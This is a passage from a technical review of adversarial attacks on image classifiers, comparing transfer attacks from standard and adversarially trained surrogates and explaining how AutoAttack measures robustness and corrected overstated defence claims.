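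Crawford and colleagues explain the gap differently. At 8/255, over 90% of the successful attacks on that classifier changed features that other networks with the same training also used, so bugs were not the main problem. They argue that a robust feature can contain non-robust ones, which standard training on the rebuilt pictures picks up again. If so, a robust model's advantage comes from how it processes an image, and rebuilding the pictures can't fully transfer it to another model.

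### Alignment measured on ImageNet models

Djilani and colleagues measured alignment on standard and robust ImageNet models. For every pair of surrogate and target, they computed both models' gradients of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the pixels of each of 1,000 photographs. They then took the cosine between the two gradients for each photograph and averaged it over all the photographs.

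Robust targets aligned better with robust surrogates than with standard ones, even when the robust surrogate differed greatly in architecture and size. The first-order account predicts this, since perturbations computed on robust surrogates usually transfer better to robust targets. The result also suggests that adversarial training makes quite different architectures respond to similar changes in an image.

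The measurement is a limited test of the account. It uses the ordinary cosine, which is the relevant measure for L2 attacks, but the attacks in the study had L-infinity budgets. It also compares gradients only at the unaltered photograph, although most of the attacks take many steps away from it. Robust surrogates differ from standard ones in more than their gradients, so the result doesn't prove that alignment makes their perturbations transfer.

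Awad and colleagues used integrated gradients to see which parts of an image a model's gradients emphasize. This method scores each pixel by adding up the gradients as the image brightens from black to normal. In a photograph of an ostrich, the head, body and legs scored highly for an adversarially trained DenseNet121. For the standard version, feather texture and patches of background had more weight.

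They conclude that robust models share features that correspond to whole objects, while standard models rely more on local details. This agrees with the account of robust and non-robust features, but it rests on a few sample images, which are weak evidence. They also found exceptions, in which perturbations transferred well between closely related standard networks, such as DenseNet121 and DenseNet201, whose integrated gradients looked alike.

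### How far the linear estimate can be trusted

The published success rates allow a rough estimate of alignment on the robust ResNet50. They imply that, on more than a quarter of the images, AutoAttack succeeded at 4/255 but LGV failed at 16/255, four times the budget. If the loss were linear over that range, LGV's direction on those images would be less than a quarter as effective as the best one.

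But the loss is not linear over that range. The linear approximation works best when the perturbation is small or the loss curves only slightly. At 16/255, neither condition is certain to hold, and the gradient at the original image may poorly predict the slope further away.

In the MNIST experiment, perturbations computed on other models easily fooled random forests, which combine many decision trees. The formula would predict that no perturbation works on a random forest, because its output changes in jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. But one tree branched on whether a certain pixel value was above 0.002, and the attack raised that value from 0 to 0.028.

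Demontis and colleagues found cases where a transferred attack beat a white-box one, which the formula implies can never happen. Those attacks tampered with training data, but they cite an earlier report of the same thing for adversarial examples. Their explanation is that a search on a smoother surrogate can get past poor local peaks that would trap a search on the target.

A small gradient isn't proof of robustness either. Cross-entropy has a tiny gradient when a model is very confident, even if a slightly larger perturbation would change its answer, and gradient masking can be just as misleading. Dividing the margin by the gradient of the score itself avoids part of this problem, but still assumes that the score falls linearly.

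### Smoother losses and shifted boundaries

Djilani and colleagues think that attacks such as MI-FGSM fail because adversarial training smooths the loss, which disrupts the gradient directions these attacks rely on. For models also trained on heavily altered images, they suggest that the decision boundary has moved.

Their experiments don't separate these explanations. They link each attack to one theory of transfer and treat its failure as evidence about that theory's mechanism. For example, they link MI-FGSM to similar gradients and Admix to non-robust features. Both attacks fooled the robust ResNet50 less than 3% of the time at 4/255, but both follow a standard surrogate's gradient, so poor alignment would explain both failures equally well.

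Crawford and colleagues tested one form of smoothness separately. Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, is a training method that looks for weights $w$ at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|v\|\le r} L(w+v,\,x,\,y)\Big]$$

The formula for sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) resembles the one for adversarial training, but its perturbation $v$ changes the weights instead of the image. SAM reduced the share of bugs and gave some protection against the smallest perturbations. At a perturbation size of 1/255, the SAM-trained model kept 79.1% accuracy, compared with 66.5% for ordinary training. At 5/255, both models fell to 0.7%, while the adversarially trained model still had 78.8%.

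They then measured how large a perturbation had to be to change the features that a model uses. They computed each perturbation from gradients on other networks trained the same way, then tested it on the model in question. The average size needed was about 3.3/255 for both the standard and SAM-trained models, but 13/255 for the adversarially trained model. The flatter loss from SAM therefore didn't make the features more robust.

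Each model was attacked using surrogates with the same kind of training, so a mismatch between standard and robust models can't explain the fourfold difference. Robust models resist even perturbations from similarly trained models better than standard models do. The experiment doesn't rule out a role for other kinds of smoothness, because SAM flattens the loss with respect to the weights, while an attacker changes the image.

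Nobody has tested the decision-boundary explanation as directly. Djilani and colleagues base it partly on the better results of Square and SignFlip at 16/255. But these attacks probe the target's own boundary and can find it wherever it lies, so their success doesn't show that the boundary has stayed in place.

The boundary explanation may not be a separate one. For a linear model, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, and the distance to the boundary is $m/S$. Turning the boundary therefore changes the alignment, and moving it further away raises the white-box distance. In a nonlinear network the two explanations can differ, because the boundary may bend in ways that can't be predicted from the gradient at the original image. To tell them apart, researchers could move from each image along the surrogate's perturbation until the robust model's prediction changes, then compare that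 distance with the one predicted from the two models' gradients.

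## Which changes make a transferred attack work better against a robust model?

The simplest change is to compute the same attack on an adversarially trained surrogate, since many such models are free to download. Perturbations computed on a standard model mostly fail against a robust one because the two models' gradients point in different directions.

### Replacing the standard surrogate with a robust one

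Djilani and colleagues tested this change with a budget of 4/255. Attacks that need one surrogate used a WideResNet-101-2, first a standard version and then an adversarially trained one. For BASES and TREMBA, they replaced the usual group of standard models with robust surrogates, including Swin-B, a smaller relative of Swin-L. The table gives success rates (%) for nine of the eleven attacks on three of the five targets. The two omitted attacks, VMI-FGSM and VNI-FGSM, had success rates close to those of MI-FGSM when the surrogate was robust.

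| Attack | Swin-L, standard surrogate | Swin-L, robust surrogate | Robust ResNet18, standard surrogate | Robust ResNet18, robust surrogate | Standard ResNet50, standard surrogate | Standard ResNet50, robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 0.51 | 8.94 | 0.98 | 12.44 | 51.62 | 15.96 |
| DI-FGSM | 0.88 | 8.72 | 1.51 | 13.83 | 65.95 | 15.28 |
| TI-FGSM | 1.22 | 6.78 | 2.04 | 12.39 | 41.50 | 8.48 |
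| Admix | 0.93 | 8.21 | 1.88 | 14.40 | 64.75 | 15.22 |
| UAP | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 7.11 | 0.73 |
| Ghost | 0.53 | 8.16 | 1.13 | 14.15 | 49.36 | 17.95 |
| LGV | 1.10 | 1.57 | 2.17 | 2.78 | 87.39 | 81.34 |
| BASES | 1.26 | 12.55 | 2.36 | 11.95 | 81.08 | 17.94 |
| TREMBA | 1.25 | 4.40 | 4.06 | 10.58 | 89.56 | 67.54 |

Replacing standard surrogates with robust ones raised the success rate against Swin-L from 1.26% to 12.55% for BASES and from 0.53% to 8.16% for Ghost. Across all eleven attacks and four robust targets, the average gain was about 6.5 percentage points. The choice of surrogate mattered far more than the choice of attack. With a robust surrogate, MI-FGSM, one of the oldest attacks in the study, fooled Swin-L about seven times as often as the best of the eleven attacks did with standard surrogates.

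Some of BASES's lead on Swin-L may come from using Swin-B, which resembles the target in both architecture and training. On the ResNet18, which Swin-B resembles less, BASES did slightly worse than MI-FGSM.

The average gain was smallest, about 4 points, on a target that combines a robust model with a standard one. Perturbations from standard surrogates already had some effect on that target, probably through its standard model.

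LGV gained almost nothing because its extra training erased the surrogate's robustness, which supports the importance of robustness itself. Djilani and colleagues ran AutoAttack on ten of the models that this training produced from a robust WideResNet, and all ten had a robust accuracy of 0%. Ten Ghost networks made from the same WideResNet averaged 51.54%. LGV therefore behaved as if its surrogate were a standard model. It still fooled the standard ResNet50 on 81.34% of images, while Ghost fooled it on only 17.95%.

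Against the standard ResNet50, robust surrogates lowered success rates by 35 percentage points on average. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained therefore has to guess which kind of surrogate to use, and a wrong guess in either direction lowers the success rate. The highest success rate on any of the four robust targets was 14.40%, so even an attacker who correctly guesses that the target is robust fails on most images.

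### Transfer between models of many architectures

Awad and colleagues also found that robust surrogates work better against robust targets, but their results for standard targets were the opposite. They adversarially trained 36 architectures on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 2/255 and paired each with a standard version. To save computation, they used "free" adversarial training, which computes the gradients for the perturbation and the weights in the same backward pass. It repeats each batch of images, here four times, so that the perturbation can build up.

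For the transfer test, they used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions. They attacked 2,000 photographs with a budget of 16/255, using an attack called MIG (momentum integrated gradient). MIG works like MI-FGSM, but replaces the ordinary gradient with the integrated gradients described earlier. For pixel value $x_i$, this is approximately

$$\text{IG}_i \approx x_i \cdot \frac{1}{s}\sum_{k=1}^{s} \frac{\partial f\big(\tfrac{k}{s}\,x\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

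where $f$ is the model's output and $s$ is the number of brightness levels, here 20. Averaging over them makes the attack depend less on the slope at any one point.

Awad and colleagues report the targets' average accuracy under attack, which was lowest, at 13.16%, when both models were robust. The attack caused only part of the corresponding 87% error rate, because the robust targets classified only 64.3% of the unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 78.3% for the standard targets. The last column of the table excludes the mistakes made on unaltered photographs, assuming that the attack never corrected one. All figures in the table are percentages.

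| Surrogate | Target | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Correctly classified images fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | 64.3 | 13.16 | 80 |
| Standard | Robust | 64.3 | 48.09 | 25 |
| Robust | Standard | 78.3 | 26.58 | 66 |
| Standard | Standard | 78.3 | 32.88 | 58 |

The correction changes the size of the effects but not their ranking. Against robust targets, a robust surrogate fooled about three times as many of the correctly classified images as a standard one did. Awad and colleagues conclude that adversarial training leaves robust models especially vulnerable to one another, but that depends on how vulnerability is measured. Robust surrogates lowered accuracy by about 51 percentage points on robust targets and 52 on standard ones, so the percentage of correctly classified images fooled is higher for robust targets because their accuracy was lower to begin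 with.

A robust surrogate works best when its architecture also resembles the target's. When both models were robust convolutional networks, the target's accuracy fell to 9.02% on average. A robust ViT-Tiny, the only transformer among the surrogate architectures, left the robust convolutional targets with about 24% accuracy but cut the one robust transformer target, ViT-Base, to 6.90%. (The paper's text gives 11.95% for transfer between robust transformers, but its full results show 6.90%, which also fits the overall average.)

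### Why the studies disagree about standard targets

Djilani and colleagues found that robust surrogates made attacks on a standard model much less effective, while Awad and colleagues found that they made such attacks slightly more effective. The two experiments differ in at least four ways.

One difference is the budget, 4/255 against 16/255. In the earlier worked example with 101 input values, a perturbation made on the standard model fools that model at a budget of 0.30, while one made on the robust model needs a budget of 3.0 to fool it. Above 3.0, both work, so a larger budget can hide the disadvantage of a robust surrogate. But in that example it never makes the robust surrogate better than the standard one, so something else must account for the better results that Awad and colleagues got with robust surrogates.

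The attacks also differ, since Djilani and colleagues did not include MIG among the eleven they used. But MIG isn't unusually strong against robust models when the surrogate is standard. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, MIG scored 41.2% on the adversarially trained model and MI-FGSM scored 40.6%, or about 5% and 4% after removing the assumed clean mistakes. The large gain that Awad and colleagues found against robust targets therefore probably came from the surrogates. It is unclear whether MIG also gets more out of a robust surrogate when the target is standard.

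Similarity between surrogate and target may explain part of the disagreement. Djilani and colleagues attacked a standard ResNet50 using a standard WideResNet-101-2 from the same family. Standard surrogates also did better than robust ones in the closest pairings that Awad and colleagues tested. A standard DenseNet121 cut the accuracy of a standard DenseNet201 to 8.45%, while a robust DenseNet121 cut it to 11.95%. When EfficientNet-B0 attacked EfficientNet-B7, accuracy fell to 14.35% with the standard surrogate and 22.90% with the robust one. These gaps are much smaller than 35 points, so similarity probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

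The robust surrogates also differed greatly in robustness. The four that Awad and colleagues used kept 7% to 14% accuracy under a 20-step white-box PGD attack at 4/255. The Ghost networks made from Djilani and colleagues' WideResNet kept about 52% under AutoAttack, which is normally a harder test. The two studies may therefore have tested different levels of robustness, rather than just robust and standard surrogates.

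### How a little robustness changes a surrogate

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon trained ResNet50 surrogates with different L2 budgets for adversarial training, from 0 (standard training) to 5. They used each surrogate to compute targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 300 steps and an L-infinity budget of 16/255. The attack used momentum, random image transformations and a blurred gradient to try to raise the score of the chosen class.

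The table shows the percentage of photographs that standard targets assigned to the chosen class. CLIP, the last target listed, was trained to match images with written descriptions rather than to sort them into fixed classes.

| Target | Surrogate trained at 0 | Surrogate trained at 0.1 | Surrogate trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| ResNet50V2 | 15.3 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
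| DenseNet121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |
| Average of ten targets | 35.0 | 62.5 | 52.2 |

Training the surrogate with a budget of only 0.1 nearly doubled the average success rate. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 photograph, that budget would change each value by less than a tenth of 1/255. Larger budgets helped further against the two transformers but hurt against the other eight targets. Against DenseNet121, the surrogate trained with a budget of 1 did worse than the standard surrogate.

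Springer and colleagues also attacked five adversarially trained targets, all trained with an L2 budget of 3. Perturbations from the standard surrogate failed to transfer, even though they were larger than the ones used to train the targets. Success rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust. The best surrogate for attacking robust targets is therefore more robust than the slightly robust one that works best against standard targets.

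To find out why, Springer and colleagues tested how far models share internal features. They took a pair of photographs and perturbed the second until the surrogate's last internal layer responded to it much as it did to the first. They then showed both photographs to another model and measured the cosine similarity of its responses. If the two models rely on the same features, the other model should also respond similarly to both photographs.

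With VGG16 as the other model, the average cosine over 9,900 pairs was 0.333 for the standard surrogate. It rose to 0.528 for the surrogate trained with a budget of 0.1 and fell back to 0.333 for the one trained with a budget of 5. The other standard models also matched best at an intermediate level of robustness. For CLIP, the best training budget was 1.

Springer and colleagues infer that two standard networks may share fewer features than their joint vulnerability suggests, while a slightly robust network shares features with all of them. They suggest that as the training budget grows, the surrogate begins to ignore non-robust features that standard models still use, so perturbations made on it don't alter those features.

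This could reconcile the other two studies. If the surrogates that Awad and colleagues trained were only slightly robust, they would help against standard targets. The stronger WideResNet that Djilani and colleagues used would be more robust than is ideal for attacking standard targets, so it would make those attacks worse. Both would still help against robust targets, as both studies found.

The explanation is plausible but unproven, partly because the training budgets use different norms. An L-infinity perturbation of 2/255 can have an L2 length of up to 3.04 on a 224 × 224 photograph, about 30 times the L2 training budget that worked best against most standard targets. But training at 2/255 doesn't necessarily make a model robust to every L2 perturbation of that length, so there is no simple conversion between the two budgets. Springer and colleagues also measured targeted success at 16/255,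 while Djilani and colleagues measured untargeted success at 4/255. A direct test would be to train one architecture at several L-infinity budgets between 0 and 4/255, then run the same untargeted attack from each version at 4/255 and 16/255.

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) later studied surrogates trained on mildly perturbed images. Djilani and colleagues describe it as confirming that transfer is affected by how smooth the surrogate is and how similar its gradients are to the target's. If so, a small amount of adversarial training could help by smoothing the surrogate's loss, as long as the surrogate's gradients don't become too different from those of standard models. Djilani and colleagues regard their own results on much more robust models as complementary.

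### Stopping the surrogate's training early

Stopping the surrogate's training early, another way to smooth it, doesn't seem to help between robust models. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (Miller and Vosoughi, 2020) saved a copy of each surrogate after every epoch and attacked from the unfinished versions. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), MI-FGSM cut the accuracy of a standard GoogLeNet to 26.64% when the surrogate was a fully trained ResNet18, and to 5.62% when it was an earlier version of the same ResNet18.

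Their explanation is that the unfinished models had gradients more like those of other networks and a loss with less curvature, which leaves fewer local peaks where an attack can get stuck. A regression on these two quantities, adjusted for the surrogate's architecture, accounted for 68% of the variation in the targets' accuracy under attack.

Miller and Vosoughi then repeated the test between two adversarially trained ResNet18 networks, and the advantage of early stopping disappeared. They found it only when the models were not robust to iterative attacks. Adversarial training may already have smoothed the loss, leaving little for early stopping to improve. This experiment did not include a standard surrogate stopped early in training and used against a robust target, but it suggests that a better surrogate for standard models may not be better for robust ones.

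### Better gradients from a standard surrogate

Two attacks in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues did much better against the adversarially trained model without starting from a robust surrogate. The reported success rates were 70.8% for DRA and 60.9% for OPS, compared with 49.7% for GRA, one of the best gradient-based attacks. If the model misclassified 38% of the unaltered photographs, as before, DRA fooled it on about 53% of the rest, OPS on 37% and GRA on 19%.

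DRA fine-tunes the surrogate before the attack so that its gradients follow the distribution of the data. The attack then pushes an image away from how its class usually looks. This perturbation should depend less on the weaknesses of one network, and it might also affect a robust model. LGV also retrains its surrogate, but it only produces more standard models when it starts from a standard one.

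OPS changes how the attack computes the gradient and leaves the surrogate's weights alone. At each step, it averages over transformed copies of the image and over random perturbations. For random perturbations $\eta$, the average gradient is the gradient of a smoothed loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[\nabla_x L(x+\eta, y)\big] = \nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[L(x+\eta, y)\big]$$

Averaging keeps slopes that persist over a wider area and tends to cancel those that exist only very close to the image. This may give a standard surrogate some of the smoothness that adversarial training provides, but it can't add features the surrogate never learned.

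Both explanations need testing, for instance by measuring whether the gradients DRA and OPS produce align better with those of robust models. The success rates come from a single adversarially trained target, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The OPS result needs particular caution because its targeted results on the same model are odd.

### What the 16/255 budget contributes

Much of the attacks' success in these experiments comes from the large perturbation budget. Awad and colleagues trained their robust models on perturbations of up to 2/255 and attacked them with perturbations of up to 16/255, eight times as large. They also ran a white-box attack, 20-step PGD, on the same models at smaller budgets, which allows a rough comparison.

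Averaged over the eight robust targets, PGD left 50.6% accuracy at 1/255, 36.4% at 2/255, 16.0% at 4/255 and 10.1% at 5/255. Perturbations from standard surrogates, at 16/255, left 48.09%. They therefore did about as much damage as a white-box attack with slightly more than 1/255. Perturbations from robust surrogates left 13.16%, which matches a white-box attack with between 4/255 and 5/255. The robust surrogate made the same 16/255 go about four times as far, but still wasted most of it. (The comparison is approximate because the two tests used different attacks and different samples of photographs.)

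Djilani and colleagues found a similar effect on the robust ResNet18, where switching to a robust surrogate helped about as much as quadrupling the perturbation budget. MI-FGSM fooled the model on 12.44% of images at 4/255 with a robust surrogate, and on 12.40% at 16/255 with a standard one. For DI-FGSM, VMI-FGSM, VNI-FGSM, Admix and Ghost, the success rates in these two settings were also within two percentage points of each other.

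On Swin-L, using a robust surrogate instead of a standard one helped more than quadrupling the perturbation budget. MI-FGSM reached a success rate of 8.94% at 4/255 with the robust surrogate, but only 3.43% at 16/255 with a standard one. TREMBA was an exception and gained more from the larger budget, reaching 16.41% at 16/255 with standard surrogates, compared with 4.40% at 4/255 with robust ones.

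An attacker could combine a robust surrogate with a larger budget. Awad and colleagues did this, but only against targets that keep between 11% and 19% accuracy under PGD at 4/255. Swin-L keeps nearly 60% under AutoAttack at the same budget. Djilani and colleagues used only standard surrogates in their 16/255 tests, so their results don't show how often a robust surrogate would fool a model as strong as Swin-L at that larger budget.

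## How is the robustness of an adversarially trained model measured?

Researchers measure a model's robustness by attacking it using its own gradients. The result of a transfer attack also depends on how well the surrogate matches the target, so it is a poor measure of the target's own robustness. Djilani and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with and without access to its gradients, using a perturbation budget of 4/255 for every attack. Salman and colleagues had released the model in 2020.

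| Attack | What it uses | Images fooled (%) | Images left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | A standard surrogate | 1.68 | 98.32 |
| LGV | Many standard surrogates | 2.92 | 97.08 |
| TREMBA | Surrogates and the target's scores | 3.56 | 96.44 |
| SignFlip | The target's predicted class | 4.29 | 95.71 |
| Square | The target's scores | 16.05 | 83.95 |
| AutoAttack | The target's weights, gradients and scores | 43.84 | 56.16 |

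Each row tests the same model with a different attack. The model appears almost immune to perturbations of this size under MI-FGSM, but it fails on more than 40% of images under AutoAttack.

Djilani and colleagues also list a robust accuracy of 34.96% for this model, below the 56.16% in the table. The lower figure also counts as errors the photographs that the model misclassifies without any attack. The two figures are consistent if the model classifies about 62% of unaltered photographs correctly, because 56.16% of 62% is about 35%.

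### Where plain PGD falls short

Testing a model with a white-box attack, which has full access to the weights, can still overestimate its robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results from two such attacks on a CIFAR-10 network trained with a fast, single-step form of adversarial training. With perturbations limited to 8/255, the network kept 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD but only 42.43% under AutoAttack.

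*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes PGD's overestimates of robustness mainly to its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss.

A fixed step size can make PGD miss the highest loss, even for a single pixel value. Suppose the loss is highest when that value rises by 3/255, and PGD moves in steps of 2/255. The change goes from 0 to 2/255, then alternates between 4/255 and 2/255, never reaching 3/255. A smaller step would reach the peak, but it would also make the attack slow to explore the rest of the allowed range.

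Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps of PGD with momentum on well-known robust models, using seven step sizes from twice the perturbation budget down to a hundredth of it. The loss usually levelled off after a few steps, below the values a better search reached, so the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

The second problem comes from the loss. Write $z_i$ for the score that the network gives class $i$, and $p_i$ for the probability it computes from the scores. The cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, and its gradient is

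$$\nabla_x \text{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the model is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so every term in the gradient is also close to 0. With two classes, the gradient is proportional to $1-p_y$, which depends only on the difference between the two scores.

| Gap between the scores | $1-p_y$ |
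|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.000045 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 |

PGD under the L-infinity norm uses only the signs of the gradient, so a small gradient causes problems only through rounding. Networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, in which 0.999999998 rounds to 1. At a gap of 20, the computer therefore stores $p_y$ as exactly 1, and the first term of the gradient disappears. PGD's steps then serve only to raise the wrong class's score, and no longer to lower the correct one's. At a gap of 110, the other probability also rounds to zero, so the whole gradient is zero and PGD's steps don't change the image.

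A defence can produce this effect without making the model any more robust. If the scores are 11 and 0, multiplying every score by ten widens the gap from 11 to 110. The model still gives the same answer to every image, but PGD with cross-entropy stops working.

Croce and Hein found this problem in a published defence, a CIFAR-10 network from *Controlling Neural Level Sets*. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero. When they divided the network's scores by a constant, which changed none of its predictions, PGD became much more effective. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes a loss called MIFPE, intended to reduce the rounding errors in the cross-entropy gradient.

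Ordinary adversarial training is less likely to cause the problem. Croce and colleagues found that most L-infinity-robust CIFAR-10 models are underconfident, meaning they assign their predictions lower probabilities than their accuracy justifies. This may be why cross-entropy works fairly well on Mądry and colleagues' network but fails badly on some defences that add other techniques.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

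AutoAttack's first component, Auto-PGD (APGD), replaces the fixed step size with one that shrinks when progress slows. The first step is twice the budget, so with a budget of 4/255 it is 8/255, enough to cross the whole allowed range. Each move combines three quarters of the new step with one quarter of the previous move.

In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

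- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since.

For example, if 14 or fewer of the 19 steps between steps 22 and 41 raised the loss, APGD halves the step size and continues from the best perturbation found so far. The first stage is long so that the attack can explore widely. Later checkpoints are closer together because small steps are for refining a good perturbation. The second condition stops APGD from going round in a loop.

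APGD's new step rule made the attack stronger, but only slightly on average. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. With cross-entropy loss, APGD lowered accuracy further than the best of the six on 32 models. Average accuracy was 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the PGD version that was most often the best of the six.

Changing the loss made a bigger difference. With a new loss, called the difference of logits ratio or DLR, APGD's average fell to 48.53%. ("Logits" is another name for the scores.) The formula is

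$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ is the highest score and $z_{\pi_3}$ the third highest. The numerator is the correct class's lead over its strongest rival. The loss is negative while the model is right and positive once it is wrong.

Suppose the correct class has a score of 5 and the other two classes have 3 and 1. The DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all three scores by ten gives −(50 − 30)/(50 − 10), which is still −0.5, whereas cross-entropy would fall from 0.14 to about 0.000000002. A defence therefore can't weaken the DLR loss by rescaling its scores. Adding the same number to every score also leaves the DLR loss unchanged.

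An older loss by Carlini and Wagner uses only the numerator of DLR. It usually does about as well as DLR, but it still depends on the scale of the scores. Its results were up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR's and at most 5 points better.

AutoAttack runs APGD once with cross-entropy and then nine times with a targeted version of DLR, each time with a different wrong class $t$:

$$\text{Targeted-DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}$$

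The denominator has to change because $t$ may be the class with the third-highest score. With the old denominator, the fraction would then always equal 1, so its gradient would be zero.

Although the search is targeted, any wrong answer counts as a success. The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered image. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. An untargeted search can spend all its steps pushing towards the highest-scoring wrong class even when another is easier to reach. The targeted version reduced accuracy further than the untargeted one in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet.

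The third component, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer instead of the highest loss within a budget. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a chosen wrong class as flat near the current image. Under the L-infinity norm, the estimated distance to that boundary is

$$\frac{z_y - z_t}{\|\nabla_x (z_y - z_t)\|_1}$$

If the scores differ by 2 and the absolute slopes add up to 150, the estimate is 2/150, or about 3.4/255. The real boundary curves, so FAB repeats the estimate as it moves. AutoAttack counts the result as a success only if the perturbation fits within the budget. FAB also runs against nine wrong classes. An untargeted version would need the gradient of every class's score at each step, which takes too much computation for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

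FAB uses the gradients of the scores themselves, so a vanishing cross-entropy gradient doesn't affect it. Square, the last component, uses no gradients and searches at random, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

### How the results are combined

AutoAttack runs the four components in order and passes on only the images that have survived so far. An image counts as robust if the model classifies it correctly without an attack and all four components fail. Write $c_i = 1$ if the model classifies unaltered image $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise, and $s_{ik} = 1$ if component $k$ fools the model on it. Over $N$ images, the accuracy under AutoAttack is

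$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \prod_{k=1}^{4}(1 - s_{ik})$$

A single success makes the product zero, so three failed attacks can't make up for one that works.

Averaging a model's accuracy over the four attacks would be misleading. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 model by Pang and colleagues that kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 35.82% under Square, but 0% under both targeted APGD and FAB. The model's robust accuracy is zero because the attacks found an adversarial example for every picture, yet the average is about 31%, close to the 31.4% that the original paper had claimed.

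Combining attacks also helps when they do about equally well, because they may fool the model on different images. For a network trained with bilateral adversarial training, accuracy was 31.19% under FAB, 33.61% under targeted APGD, and 29.35% under all four attacks combined. So the other three attacks must have succeeded where FAB failed on at least 1.84% of the test images.

The table gives the accuracy (in %) of six models under each component of AutoAttack and under the full attack. Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation are variants of adversarial training. The *k*-winners-take-all network sets all but the largest activations in each layer to zero. The last row is an ImageNet model from the Robustness software library. Croce and Hein tested this model with a budget of 4/255 and the others with 8/255 or slightly less.

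| Model | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Feature scattering | 89.98 | 64.42 | 37.29 | 38.48 | 59.12 | 36.64 | 60.6 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 | 68.7 |
| Neural level sets | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
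| *k*-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Robustness library | 63.4 | 31.0 | 27.7 | 28.4 | 46.8 | 27.6 | 33.38 |

On Mądry and colleagues' network, targeted APGD caused nearly all of the drop in accuracy, and the other three attacks together lowered it by only another 0.24 points. On the neural level sets network, APGD with cross-entropy failed almost completely because the gradient vanished. On the *k*-winners-take-all network, FAB didn't fool the network on any image, but Square did better than any attack that used gradients.

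For the two variants of adversarial training, measured robustness depends heavily on the attack's loss. The feature scattering network's accuracy under APGD was 64.42% with cross-entropy, 48.96% with untargeted DLR and 37.29% with targeted DLR. A tester who used only cross-entropy would have overestimated this network's robust accuracy by more than 27 points, even with APGD's improved step rule.

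### How far published claims fell

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-test 49 models without random components, mostly from papers at leading conferences. They measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and more than 30 points for eight of those.

The exception was a network trained with local linearization. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.03 percentage points higher than its designers had measured, but they had run PGD for 200 steps from 180 starting points, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

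Models with simpler forms of adversarial training were nearly as accurate under AutoAttack as originally reported. Of the 15 CIFAR-10 models that kept the most accuracy at 8/255, 14 had reported figures less than six points too high. The largest drops were mostly among defences with much higher reported accuracy under attack than Mądry and colleagues' network. Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation had reported figures of 60.6% and 68.7%, compared with 47.04% for that network, but both scored more than seven points below it under AutoAttack.

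AutoAttack achieved this with the same settings for every model. Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test for new defences, not the strongest possible attack. Because the settings are fixed, defenders can't make a model look more robust by tuning the attack badly, either by accident or on purpose.

AutoAttack is less useful for comparing standard models, because nearly all of them fail. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares image classifiers on many qualities, uses a milder test because AutoAttack reduced almost all the models without adversarial training to less than 10% accuracy.

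### RobustBench

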